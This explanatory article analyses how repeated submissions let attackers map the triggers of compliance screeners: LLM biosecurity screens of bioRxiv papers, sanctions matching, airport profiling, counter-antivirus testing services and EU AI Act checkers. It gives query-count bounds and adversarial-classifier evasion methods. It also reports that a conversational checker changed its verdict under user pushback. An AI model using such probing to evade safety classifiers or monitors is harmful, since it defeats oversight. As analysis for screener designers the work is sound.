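# How attackers can learn the triggers of compliance screening tools, and how designers limit it

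## How a compliance screener decides what to escalate

A compliance screener clears some submissions, blocks others, and escalates the rest to a human reviewer or a stricter check. Banks use screeners to find sanctioned parties among their customers and payments. Universities use them to find research and shipments that may need an export licence. Companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers request, and developers of AI models screen prompts. Some screeners apply fixed rules, some use a classifier (a statistical model trained on labelled examples), and many combine the two.

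Organisations automate compliance screening because they receive far more submissions than their staff can read. But anyone who can submit repeatedly and see the results can learn which words or details cause escalation. The tool then works as an oracle, a system whose ordinary responses reveal information about itself to an attacker. How much an attacker can learn depends on how the tool reaches its decisions.

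### An export-control office

American universities must follow several sets of export rules. Texas Tech University lists the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, the State Department's arms-traffic regulations, and the Treasury's sanctions, enforced by its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). These rules can apply to foreign collaborations, visiting researchers, shipments of biological samples, and even a traveller's laptop. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024), illegal exports of biohazards were the most common violation that universities had disclosed to the Commerce Department's export bureau over the previous decade, with at least 12 disclosures. Some institutions responded by buying more screening software.

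In an invented example, a university compliance office uses a tool to check every research proposal before the university sends it to a funder. The tool's vocabulary contains 1,000 candidate terms, all technical words that appear in proposals. Any one of five of these terms sends a proposal to an export-control officer, but applicants don't know which five. The tool also uses two pieces of metadata, which are facts about the submission rather than its text. One is the foreign collaborator's country, which the applicant enters on a form, and the other is the collaborator's institution, which the office has checked itself. Either can also send a proposal to the officer. A term, pattern or piece of metadata that makes escalation or blocking more likely is called a trigger.

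### Matching terms

When a proposal arrives, the tool first compares its words with a list. The comparison can be exact or approximate ("fuzzy"), and OFAC's public search tool for its sanctions lists offers both. A setting of 100% returns only exact matches, while lower settings also return names that look or sound similar (OFAC, *How does Sanctions List Search work?*, 2021).

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent example of term matching on scientific text in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They screened 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review, for dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results could be used to cause harm. They first searched titles and abstracts for fixed strings drawn from US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate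 export controls on chemical and biological materials. The keyword list in their appendix consists of names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents, with synonyms. This stage kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

String matching can flag harmless papers and miss concerning ones. A history of an anthrax outbreak, for example, contains the word "anthrax" but nothing of concern. Sharma and colleagues expected such cases and left them to the second stage. Missed papers are harder to fix because they never reach that stage. Sharma and colleagues admit that a string filter "inevitably misses" text that carries the same meaning in different words, and they plan to replace it with a method that compares meanings. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a set of tools for AI agents that design genomes, reports a similar weakness in its hazard screen, which relies on lists of keywords and patterns that a determined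 adversary can evade by paraphrasing.

To check how many papers the bioRxiv filter missed, Sharma and colleagues drew 500 discarded papers at random and had a language model score them from 0 to 5. The average score was 0.020, which suggests the filter was right to discard most papers but is weak evidence about rare misses. A single score of 3 would have raised the average by at most 0.006, and if only one discarded paper in 500 deserved attention, the filter would have missed about 100 papers.

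### Scoring what the terms let through

Word lists cannot distinguish a vaccine study from an attempt to make a virus spread better, so many pipelines add a second stage that considers context. For their second stage, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 papers. The model scored each paper from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) in 17 categories. It repeated the scoring three times in total, with the categories in a different order each time. The pipeline averaged the three scores for each category and flagged a paper if any average reached 3.

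| Group | Categories | Papers flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | Enhanced virulence; disrupted countermeasures; treatment resistance; altered host range; aerosol transmission; altered tissue tropism; environmental persistence; weaponisation; novel properties | 114 |
| Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Pathogen able to spread widely; deliberate enhancement; transmission through the air in mammals | 142 |
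| Governance (excessive technical detail) | Quantitative parameters; culture and production methods; weaponisation-relevant details; modification details; synthesis and acquisition routes | 53 |

The screener flagged 232 papers in at least one group and 13 of those in every group. The other 768 papers also contained a listed term but scored below 3 in every group. A screener that used only keywords would therefore have sent reviewers more than four times as many papers.

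It is unclear whether the 232 papers are the right ones, because Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human check on the scores. They say explicitly that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous or its writers careless. For example, their method flagged a paper by Gracias and colleagues on how bat coronaviruses spill over into people, which is ordinary public-health work, for its detail on host range, tissue tropism and pandemic potential.

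The scores also wobble. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed with one another, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual bar for firm conclusions is 0.80, and GPT-4.1 cleared it in none of the 17 categories. It cleared 0.67, the bar for exploratory work, in eight. The governance categories, which the team had devised for this study, included the worst of them. (Some category names in the reliability table do not match the definitions in the appendix, so it is safer to rely on the overall count than on the figure for any one category.)

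The choice of model mattered even more. On the same 1,000 papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.162 and gpt-oss:120b gave 0.19, so a cut-off of 3 is much stricter with gpt-oss:120b.

### The threshold and the two errors

The threshold is the score at which a screener stops clearing submissions and starts to escalate or block them. Wherever an operator sets it, the screener will still make some false alarms, in which it escalates or blocks a harmless submission, and some misses, in which it clears a harmful one.

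Two street addresses show why no threshold setting removes both misses and false alarms. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, tested screening methods on pairs of similar names and addresses. Suppose a sanctions list holds "20 Rue Auguste Vacquerie". One customer is at "20 Rue A. Vacquerie", which is the same address, and another is at "22 Rue Auguste Vauquelin", which is a different one. A common fuzzy method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. It scores the same address as 75% similar to the listed one and the different address as 83% similar. With a threshold of 70%, the tool flags both customers, giving one correct alert and one false alarm. At 80%, it misses the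 same address and still flags the different one. At 90%, it flags neither, which avoids the false alarm but leaves the miss.

Allen and Hatfield found the same trade-off across 2,756 such pairs, using thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. As the threshold rose, the fuzzy methods gained precision (the share of alerts that are true matches), but their recall (the share of true matches that raise an alert) fell sharply. Changing the threshold affected the language models much less, because their scores bunched near 0 and near 100, with few pairs in between. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the language models raised 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more true matches.

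That is a large gain, but the test conditions were favourable. Allen and Hatfield had GPT-4o help write the difficult variants and asked for subtle, plausible deviations. The organisations and addresses came from ten countries whose languages all use the Roman alphabet, and the data included no deliberate attempts at disguise.

A bank that misses a sanctioned customer risks penalties, while a false alarm delays an honest customer and takes up a reviewer's time. Regulators let the operator decide how to balance these two errors. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold for its own search tool and told users to set one based on their own assessment of risk.

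An operator can also set two thresholds and treat scores between them as uncertain. Allen and Hatfield's cascade treated pairs that scored below 45 on a quick fuzzy comparison as different and pairs above 98 as matches, and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. In many compliance offices, a person handles the uncertain cases.

### What the reviewer does

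An alert, or "hit", at this stage is only a potential match. The University of Arizona (2020) teaches its staff that resolving one may require details such as a date of birth or a street address.

The University of North Carolina's *Clearing Alerts in RPS* (2025) describes how to review alerts from restricted party screening, which checks names against government lists. The reviewer first checks that the match is of the right type, since a search for a person sometimes returns a ship. The reviewer then checks the full name. For an individual, a match without both a first and a last name is a false positive. After that, the reviewer compares birth date, nationality, passport number and address. For organisations, the software grades its alerts, and staff may clear the lowest grade themselves but must pass anything higher to the Export Compliance Office. That office can also issue a blanket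 opinion on a recurring false alarm so that staff don't have to review it in full each time.

In the invented office, the tool clears a proposal within seconds if it contains none of the five terms and nothing in its metadata stands out. If the proposal contains one of the terms, an officer reads it and then clears it, asks for changes, or starts a licence application. The applicant will usually notice the difference, if only because an officer's review takes longer.

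### Declared and verified metadata

Much of what sends a university proposal to review lies outside its scientific text. The University of Houston's *Proposal Stage* describes a routine in which the lead researcher fills in a checklist before submission, and the export-control office looks for risks including collaborators in high-risk countries, foreign government agencies, and work that must take place in a sanctioned country. The *Screening Procedures Matrix 2026* (2026), a university's internal guide, treats travel similarly. If a trip is to a country of concern, research security staff screen the people and organisations the traveller will meet. For other destinations, screening is at their discretion.

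These facts share a weakness in that the office learns them from the person under review. They are declared metadata, meaning that the sender has stated them but nobody has checked them yet. Verified metadata are facts that the screener's operator has confirmed from another source. Academic publishing has mostly relied on declared metadata. STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, a report from the publishers' trade association, describes a tradition in which journals often asked for no proof of identity beyond a working email address.

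In the invented office, the applicant types in the collaborator's country and can easily enter a different one tomorrow. If the country caused the escalation, the new entry removes the cause. The office looks up the collaborator's institution itself, so to change that record the applicant would have to find a different collaborator or deceive the office. A declared field therefore works well as a trigger for honest and careless applicants but badly for anyone willing to lie.

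Hiding a collaborator or affiliation carries no penalty at the moment of screening, but it may later. Northwestern University (2025) warns its researchers against simply removing a restricted collaborator's name from a paper, since funders may see that as concealment. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that a senior researcher lost four awards worth more than $1 million in total after investigators found undisclosed foreign affiliations. Such penalties deter people who have a career and a grant to lose, but they do much less to deter someone who submits under a false identity.

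Screeners don't verify everything, mostly because verification is slow. When NSF compares what researchers have told it with outside sources and finds a mismatch, the mismatch is only a "potential inconsistency" under its guidelines. A trained office must confirm that the records concern the right person, and it may write to the researcher's institution and ask for an answer within 30 days. The inconsistency counts as verified only after human review. An office can do that much work for an institution, which it checks once and may see again in dozens of proposals, but probably not for every box on every form.

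## When a screener's answers help an attacker

Suppose the compliance office escalates a proposal and tells the applicant which term triggered the escalation. An honest applicant can use that answer to comply, either by dropping the part of the project that needs an export licence or by applying for one. But an applicant who wants to send controlled technology abroad without a licence can use it to choose a different word, and the revised proposal may clear within seconds even though the project hasn't changed.

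A screener's answer carries a dual-use risk when an honest applicant can use it to make a project comply with the rules, but an attacker can also use it to get a prohibited project cleared by changing only what the screener sees.

The risk is greater when an attacker can easily remove the trigger without giving up the prohibited project. Wording is easy to change because a writer can describe one experiment in many ways. Declared metadata are also easy to change, but verified metadata are much harder. If an attacker could remove a trigger only by giving up the project, the office could disclose that trigger to everyone without weakening the screening.

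### What turns a screener into an oracle

A compliance screener unintentionally becomes an oracle when someone sends two proposals that differ in one word, sees the office treat them differently, and learns that the word matters, even though the screener's form has no field for asking whether a term is on the list. Four conditions make this possible, and each is a matter of degree.

The attacker needs repeated access because they learn by comparing answers. One escalation reveals little, since a long proposal contains many possible reasons for it. Ten people who each submit once and share their results can learn as much as one person who submits ten times.

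The attacker also needs to see a response. The verdict is the obvious response, but a delay, an extra form or a call from an officer can reveal the same information. An office that gives no reasons therefore hides only part of what an attacker could learn.

The screener's decisions must also be reasonably consistent. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, a change in the answer must come from a change in the text. If its decisions vary by chance, as GPT-4.1's scores did between runs on the bioRxiv papers, the attacker needs more attempts to tell a trigger from noise.

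Finally, the consequences of being flagged must be mild for the attacker. Possible consequences include a fee, a closed account, an investigation or an arrest. An attacker who loses nothing when flagged can keep trying until they give up, but one who faces arrest may get only one flagged answer and have no chance to use it.

If tests are cheap, an attacker can overcome inconsistent answers by repeating a test until the noise averages out. If the screener reveals no response at all, however, repetition doesn't help. It is hard for an operator to hide every response, because a customer whose DNA order never arrives will eventually conclude that it was flagged.

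Honest applicants also want to resubmit after correcting a mistake, know what the office decided, get the same decision as a colleague with the same project, and avoid punishment for an innocent error. An operator that takes away any of these makes the screener worse for them.

### Probing and what resembles it

Probing means submitting inputs to learn how the screener decides, rather than to get them approved. People can easily confuse it with several other events that also end with a harmful submission getting through.

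| Event | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Someone submits inputs to see how the screener responds | Answers, which may or may not prove useful |
| Ordinary miss | The screener clears a harmful submission through its own error | One clearance, without having learned anything |
| Mapping | Someone works out the triggers, or the line between what the screener clears and what it stops | Knowledge that applies to many future submissions |
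| Evasion | Someone gets one prohibited submission cleared | That clearance |
| Copying a model | Someone trains a second model on the screener's answers until it gives similar ones | A private stand-in for the screener |
| Leak of a watch list | Someone obtains the list itself | The listed triggers, without submitting anything |

Probing a screener can lead to mapping or evasion, but both can also happen without it. A former employee can map a screener from memory, and a smuggler can evade one by happening to use an unlisted word. An operator has to know which of these is happening in order to stop it, because a limit on submissions slows probing but doesn't affect the former employee.

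Operators can easily mistake an ordinary miss for the result of probing. When a screener clears a harmful submission, it has made an error, but the writer may have avoided the listed words by chance. To attribute the miss to probing, the operator would need further evidence, such as a series of earlier submissions that differed only slightly.

Copying a screening model can let an attacker predict verdicts on more submissions than a map of its triggers would, including submissions that nobody has tried yet. But the attacker may have no idea which words or details drive those verdicts, which a map would show. The attacker can also test submissions on the copy in private, without facing the operator's quotas and penalties.

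A leaked watch list can do a different kind of harm when its entries are themselves dangerous knowledge. A team that built a DNA-screening tool for AI models, including a database of 405 virus sequences, warned that any blacklist made for defenders also becomes an asset for attackers, and that this one would give someone with little expertise a head start in identifying sequences of concern. The team finished the project at a hackathon in under 48 hours and didn't test this claim. The worry is reasonable for lists of hazards, but it applies much less to a published sanctions list, from which a sanctioned company learns little it didn't already know. The five terms in the invented office fall between the two, since a leak would help an applicant avoid review but wouldn't teach anyone how to make a weapon.

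### Airport profiling

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS. It compared each passenger's data with a secret profile, calculated a "threat index", and selected the highest-scoring passengers on each flight for closer inspection. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a terrorist group could defeat CAPS without seeing the profile, because passengers know whether airport staff have searched them. The group could send its members on ordinary flights without weapons, note who was searched, and assign the attack to someone CAPS had repeatedly not selected.

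All four conditions hold in this account. Anyone can buy another ticket. Flagged passengers can tell that they have been flagged. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive who worked out from a label on his bags and repeated searches that the system had singled him out. They presume that the profile stayed the same for long periods, because the Justice Department certified it only periodically. They also assume that a passenger with no weapon and no outstanding warrant has nothing to fear from a search.

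A hypothetical example shows why a group has such an advantage. Suppose a profile either always flags a given person or never does, and each of ten people independently has a 60% chance of being someone it always flags. The chance that it flags all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one of them never draws a flag is about 99.4%. A profile that catches most individuals will almost certainly miss someone in the group, and the group can find out who that is by making a few trips.

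The calculation depends on the system giving the same person the same result on every trip. If the system flagged each person at random on 60% of trips, someone who got through yesterday would still face a 60% chance of a flag tomorrow, and the group would have learned nothing. The calculation also depends on the ten people's results being independent. A group of close friends with similar travel records might all pass or all be flagged.

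Chakrabarti and Strauss worked out what this would do to an airport's chance of catching an attacker. In their model, staff have time to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and ordinary screening, such as a metal detector, catches one 25% of the time. Under CAPS, the profile chooses 6% of passengers and chance chooses the other 2%. If c is the probability that the profile flags the attacker, the chance of an arrest is:

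0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75 × c + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 0.26 + 0.5c

With purely random searches of 8% of passengers, the chance is 29% whatever the attacker does. CAPS therefore does better than random searches when c is above 6% and worse when it is below. An attacker who hasn't probed, and whom the profile flags with probability 0.6, faces a 56% chance of arrest. After endless clean trips c falls to zero and the chance falls to 26%. (The paper puts this four percentage points below random selection, but its own figures give three.)

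Chakrabarti and Strauss stress the comparison with random searches, where the loss is small. The fall from 56% to 26% is a larger loss, and it removes the whole benefit that the profile offered against an attacker who hadn't tested it. The two chose the catch rates of 75% and 25% arbitrarily, so the exact sizes of these gaps aren't very informative. But the 6% break-even point stays the same for any catch rates, as long as thorough searches catch more attackers than ordinary screening does.

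A group can make only so many test trips, and a few clean ones are weak evidence that a member will avoid a flag next time. CAPS ranked passengers against the others on the same flight, so a member who just missed the cut-off on one flight might exceed it on the next. Chakrabarti and Strauss used a simulation to estimate how many clean trips a group would need. The real scores were confidential, so they assumed bell-shaped distributions and varied them. Attackers averaged 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30 under a moderately effective profile, compared with 70 and 20 under a highly tuned one. The standard deviation was always 20. For each test trip, the program generated 75 other passengers and checked whether the recruit was flagged. Once a recruit had made the required number of clean trips, the program sent that recruit on the attack. It simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination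 of distribution and number of trips.

When the group required four clean trips, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection. When it required six, the threat index was useless. Chakrabarti and Strauss found it striking that the quality of the profile made little difference to either result.

That finding results partly from the design of the simulation, in which the group could always find another recruit. Under the assumptions for the highly tuned profile, about 6% of ordinary passengers would score above 51 points, compared with about 83% of attackers. A group would have to discard about five recruits for every one it could use. A better profile therefore forces the group to find more recruits, a burden the simulation doesn't include. Even so, by the same formula as before, a group of ten would have roughly an 85% chance of including at least one suitable member.

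The paper has weaker evidence that anyone had used this method. Chakrabarti and Strauss claim that terrorists were "already using" it, and they cite reports in *Newsweek* that the September 11 hijackers had earlier boarded the flights they planned to attack. Those trips were a rehearsal and perhaps a form of probing, but the reports don't show that the group chose members by seeing who was flagged. They also point out that CAPS failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers, but those were ordinary misses unless the hijackers had learned how to avoid being flagged.

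The group in this example evades the profile by probing alone. It learns which of its members the profile overlooks without mapping what is in the profile, so keeping the profile secret doesn't prevent this. The system also makes no mistake on the test trips, because the people it clears are unarmed and doing nothing illegal. An auditor who reviewed those decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong.

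### Counter-antivirus services

Antivirus software screens files for malicious software (malware), and people who write malware want to know before releasing it whether it will be flagged. They could upload the file to an ordinary scanning service, but legitimate services share data about uploaded files with the antivirus community, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. A malware author who tests a file there may therefore give defenders an early copy. heise online's *Operation Endgame* gives the example of VirusTotal, a well-known scanning service that stores every file it receives.

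Counter-antivirus services let attackers test their files without exposing them to antivirus companies. Scan4You, which ran from at least 2009 until 2016, charged customers to check whether antivirus products would detect their files. It let them upload files anonymously and promised not to share anything with the antivirus community. It had at least thousands of users, who could use it without visiting its website. The developer of Citadel, a type of malware that infected more than 11 million computers, used Scan4You's programming interface to build the scanner into the Citadel toolkit. Another customer used Scan4You to test malware that thieves later used to take about 40 million card numbers from a retailer's shops. The theft cost the retailer about $292 million.

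A US jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who designed and ran the service, of conspiracy and computer intrusion. The Hacker News (2018) reported that he was sentenced to 168 months in prison that September.

Demand for services like Scan4You continued after it shut down. On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains that belonged to a similar business. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists them as AVCheck.net, Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz. AVCheck was one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. The other names refer to "crypting", the use of software to make malware harder for antivirus programs to detect. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas explained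 in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that criminals use the two services together. A customer can alter a file with one, test it with the other, and repeat until the file passes.

Investigators bought subscriptions undercover to confirm what the sites were selling, and they alleged links to known ransomware groups. Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users. In January 2026, Dutch authorities arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck, the Russian security magazine Хакер reported in *Голландская полиция арестовала создателя AVCheck* (2026).

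Most of this account comes from prosecutors and police, who have reasons to emphasise the harm, although a jury did hear the evidence against Bondars. The official statements also don't show how much difference the testing made, and the malware that hit the retailer might have got past its defences anyway. But Scan4You stayed in business for a long time, which shows that criminals would pay for answers that didn't expose them. That suggests the risk of exposure put some of them off testing on an ordinary scanner.

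These services also show that an oracle can belong to someone other than the company whose screener it exposes. According to the Netherlands Police, the services abuse legal antivirus software. The companies that make the software may never see the tests, so they can't count them or penalise anyone for them. A compliance tool that anyone can buy and install has the same weakness. If the invented office uses one, it can limit how many proposals each applicant submits, but it can't stop an attacker from testing drafts on another copy. That copy might use different settings, though.

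An attacker can benefit from a screener's answers without changing the file. Хакер points out that AVCheck's users could see which security products their malware would get past, and therefore which organisations they could attack. A terrorist group that probes CAPS instead starts with a target and uses the answers to choose whom to send. "Adjusting" to a screener's answers therefore has to include choosing targets and people, as well as rewording and disguise.

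### Checkers for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits some uses, such as recognising employees' emotions at work, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. Several organisations offer online tools that help developers find out which rules apply to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Eight are questionnaires, two work through conversation, and two analyse technical material such as a model's documentation.

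Tao and colleagues warn that users may learn to frame their answers to get a more favourable result. A user could leave out facts, choose vague descriptions, or keep talking to a conversational checker until it gives a better answer. The checker might then classify a high-risk system as low risk, and the system's developer might skip the safeguards the law requires. The researchers infer this threat from how the tools work. Their tests didn't measure how often deliberate attempts to mislead a checker would succeed, and they report no case of a company misleading one.

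The observed features of the 12 tools make the threat plausible. None showed any explicit check on whether a user's answers made sense before turning them into a legal conclusion. Seven didn't require users to register, so a user could start again as often as they liked. A bad result also has no immediate consequences, since these tools give advice and can't block anything.

One of the questionnaires, the TÜV Risk Navigator, pushed honest users towards a false answer. Anyone who selected "real-time biometric identification" got an immediate verdict that their system was prohibited. But the Act's ban concerns police use in public places, so a private company's system may be legal. To continue, such a company had to falsely say that it used none of the listed practices. It would have learned what the trigger was and how to avoid it, even if it had no wish to cheat.

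Evidence that users can persuade a checker to change its verdict is more limited. In one conversation, a checker first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its verdict to high-risk after the user objected. The first verdict was wrong, so the objection moved the checker towards the right answer. The exchange shows that pressure can change a verdict, but not that it can get a dangerous system a clean report.

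Whether this kind of gaming counts as probing depends on what the user wants. If a company rewords its answers until it gets a favourable report to show a customer, the report itself is the goal. That is closer to evasion, although the term is a loose fit because the law allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements. If the company uses the checker to learn which descriptions sound harmless, then uses those descriptions in documents for an auditor, it is probing. It is using the free checker to practise for a review that matters, much as malware authors used AVCheck. This works only to the extent that the auditor relies on those descriptions and doesn't inspect the system itself.

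Inconsistent answers also affect the two activities differently. EU AI Act Insight GPT, a conversational checker, wrongly called the system in one scenario prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Such variation makes it harder for someone probing the checker to learn what it responds to, but gives someone who needs only one favourable report more reason to try again.

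Tao and colleagues recommend checks on users' answers and an exportable record of the facts, assumptions and steps behind each result. The record would help an auditor notice that a company's description had changed, provided the company couldn't discard earlier versions. They also think a good report should identify any fact still in doubt and explain how the conclusion would change once the user supplies it. That explanation would be very helpful to an honest developer, but also to an attacker deciding which fact to misstate.

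## How much each answer reveals

The invented compliance office could return a bare verdict on each proposal, add a risk score, or list the words that matched. The bit, a unit from information theory, can be used to compare how much these responses reveal. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, and one of eight takes three. In general, picking out one of N takes log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the number x for which 2ˣ = N.

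### From trigger sets to bits

With five triggers among the office's 1,000 terms, and leaving metadata aside, the number of possible trigger sets is:

C(1000, 5) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

If an attacker considers all of the roughly 8.25 trillion possibilities equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(8.25 × 10¹²), or about 42.9, bits of information. A verdict of "cleared" or "escalated" provides at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 43 verdicts.

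Counting gives the same result without logarithms. A run of 42 verdicts has 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible outcomes. The attacker can attach only one guess to each outcome, so nearly half of the possible sets would have no outcome of their own. A run of 43 verdicts has 8.8 trillion outcomes, just enough to give each set its own.

A response with more possible values can carry more bits, so the attacker needs fewer of them.

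| Response to each proposal | Possible values | Most bits per response | Fewest responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared or escalated | 2 | 1 | 43 |
| Cleared, escalated or blocked | 3 | 1.58 | 28 |
| Number of triggers found | 6 | 2.58 | 17 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 7 |
| List of every matched trigger | 8.25 trillion | 42.9 | 1 |

These figures are upper limits. A score from 0 to 100 carries 6.66 bits only if all 101 values are equally likely. If the office's score rose by 20 points for each trigger in the proposal, it could take only six values and would reveal no more than the number of triggers. A designer should therefore count the values a tool actually produces rather than the points on its scale.

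The last row assumes a proposal that contains all 1,000 terms, which any officer would recognize as not real research. But a list of matches also reveals a lot about the triggers when the proposal is ordinary. If a proposal contains 20 vocabulary terms, the list shows which of them are triggers, whereas an escalation shows only that at least one is.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem group testing. It began in the 1940s, when the US Army wanted to screen recruits for syphilis and Robert Dorfman proposed saving tests by mixing blood from many men. A negative result would clear the whole pool, and a positive one would mean that at least one man was infected. In compliance screening, the proposal corresponds to the pool and a trigger to an infected sample. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, rate a testing method by the number of bits of information it gains per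 test.

An ideal attacker could come close to the minimum. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) proves that when triggers are a vanishing share of a growing vocabulary, someone who chooses each test based on earlier results can get arbitrarily close to one bit per answer. Real proposals are less efficient. If a first proposal contains 20 of the 1,000 terms, it has about a 10% chance of containing a trigger, so the verdict is mostly predictable and carries only about 0.46 bits. The attacker also has to make every test look like a plausible proposal, which the proof doesn't account for.

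### What the minimum assumes

The figure of 43 is a lower bound, meaning that no method can always identify the five triggers from fewer verdicts. A particular attacker may need more than 43, and an attacker with fewer may still have learned something useful.

The calculation assumes that all eight trillion sets are equally likely, but an attacker who has read the public control lists may be able to rule out many of them. If the attacker can narrow the candidates to 50 terms, only about 2.1 million sets remain, and the minimum falls to 22 verdicts. Triggers that anyone in the field could guess therefore offer less protection than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

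It also assumes that the attacker wants to be certain of the whole set. The chance of naming all five triggers correctly is at most about 1 in 7,700 after 30 verdicts, 13% after 40, and 53% after 42. These figures understate the risk, because an attacker who has found only three of the five can already keep those three out of every future proposal.

Most attackers have a particular project in mind and don't care about the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the office has escalated a proposal that contains 20 vocabulary terms, and the attacker knows that exactly one of them is responsible. Identifying it takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so the attacker needs at least five verdicts.

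These minimums also limit what a query quota (a cap on how many submissions one identity may screen in a given time) can achieve. An applicant allowed ten verdicts a year learns at most ten bits about the office's list, which would leave some eight billion possible sets if all were equally likely at the start. But ten verdicts are more than the minimum of five for finding the one offending word in a particular proposal. Five applicants who share their results have 50 verdicts, more than the minimum of 43 for the full list.

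### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Operators might hope that an unreliable screener would at least be hard to map. Suppose the office's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, independently on each submission. Each verdict then carries at most 1 − H(0.1) bits, where H is the uncertainty that the errors introduce:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each verdict still carries up to 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of questions rises from 43 to about 81. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) describes a bound of this form as folklore, meaning that it is common knowledge in the field but has no known first reference. According to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021), the limit also holds for attackers who choose each question based on earlier answers.

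The figure of 81 applies to an attacker who wants to be almost certain. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives a formula for an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong. If there are K possibilities and each answer reveals I bits, that attacker needs at least ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) ÷ I answers. For the office, with ε at 10% and I at 0.53, the minimum is about 71 answers.

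So the errors less than double the minimum number of proposals an attacker must submit to map the triggers. With them, the office clears one prohibited proposal in ten and escalates one harmless proposal in ten. This makes evasion much easier, since an attacker who submits the same prohibited proposal seven times has a 52% chance of getting it cleared at least once, without learning any triggers. Random checks avoid this problem because they can escalate harmless proposals without clearing prohibited ones.

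### Evasion without a map

An attacker could avoid every trigger by rewriting a proposal until none of the original vocabulary remained, but the funder might no longer understand the project. The attacker therefore wants to get the proposal cleared while damaging it as little as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, expressed this aim as a mathematical problem, using spam filters as their example.

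In one model of spam filtering, a message is a list of features, such as whether it contains a given word. A classifier labels every possible message positive (malicious) or negative. The spammer has an ideal message, the one that would sell the most, and a cost function that measures how much worse any other message would be. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the classifier labels negative. The spammer starts with one positive and one negative message, and can submit any message to see its label.

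Lowd and Meek named the task "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", or ACRE. They call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable if some method always finds a cleared message of minimal cost using polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The size includes the number of features and the length of the classifier's full description. If the method guarantees only a message whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

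Their main theorems concern linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and flag a message when the total exceeds a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Many spam filters worked this way. The compliance office's word list does too. It gives each trigger a weight of 1 and every other term a weight of 0, and uses a threshold of 0.

Lowd and Meek proved that when the features are continuous, an attacker can estimate every weight in the classifier as accurately as they like with polynomially many queries. If the total change to a message is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to its features, the attacker can then use these estimates to evade the classifier with a total change at most (1 + ε) times the minimum needed, for any ε above zero.

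Word filters usually have yes/no features, since a word is either present or absent. Deciding whether a particular feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Linear classifiers with yes/no features are still ACRE 2-learnable when all changes are weighted equally, which means an attacker can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without finding out which words matter.

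A plain word list is easier to map than a general linear classifier. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker can learn a rule of the form "flag any text that contains one of these words" exactly, with no more queries than there are features, which for the office means at most 1,000. Some other rules are very hard to probe. If a filter clears only two messages and the attacker already has one, finding the other could take exponentially many guesses. But a screener that strict would be useless to honest applicants.

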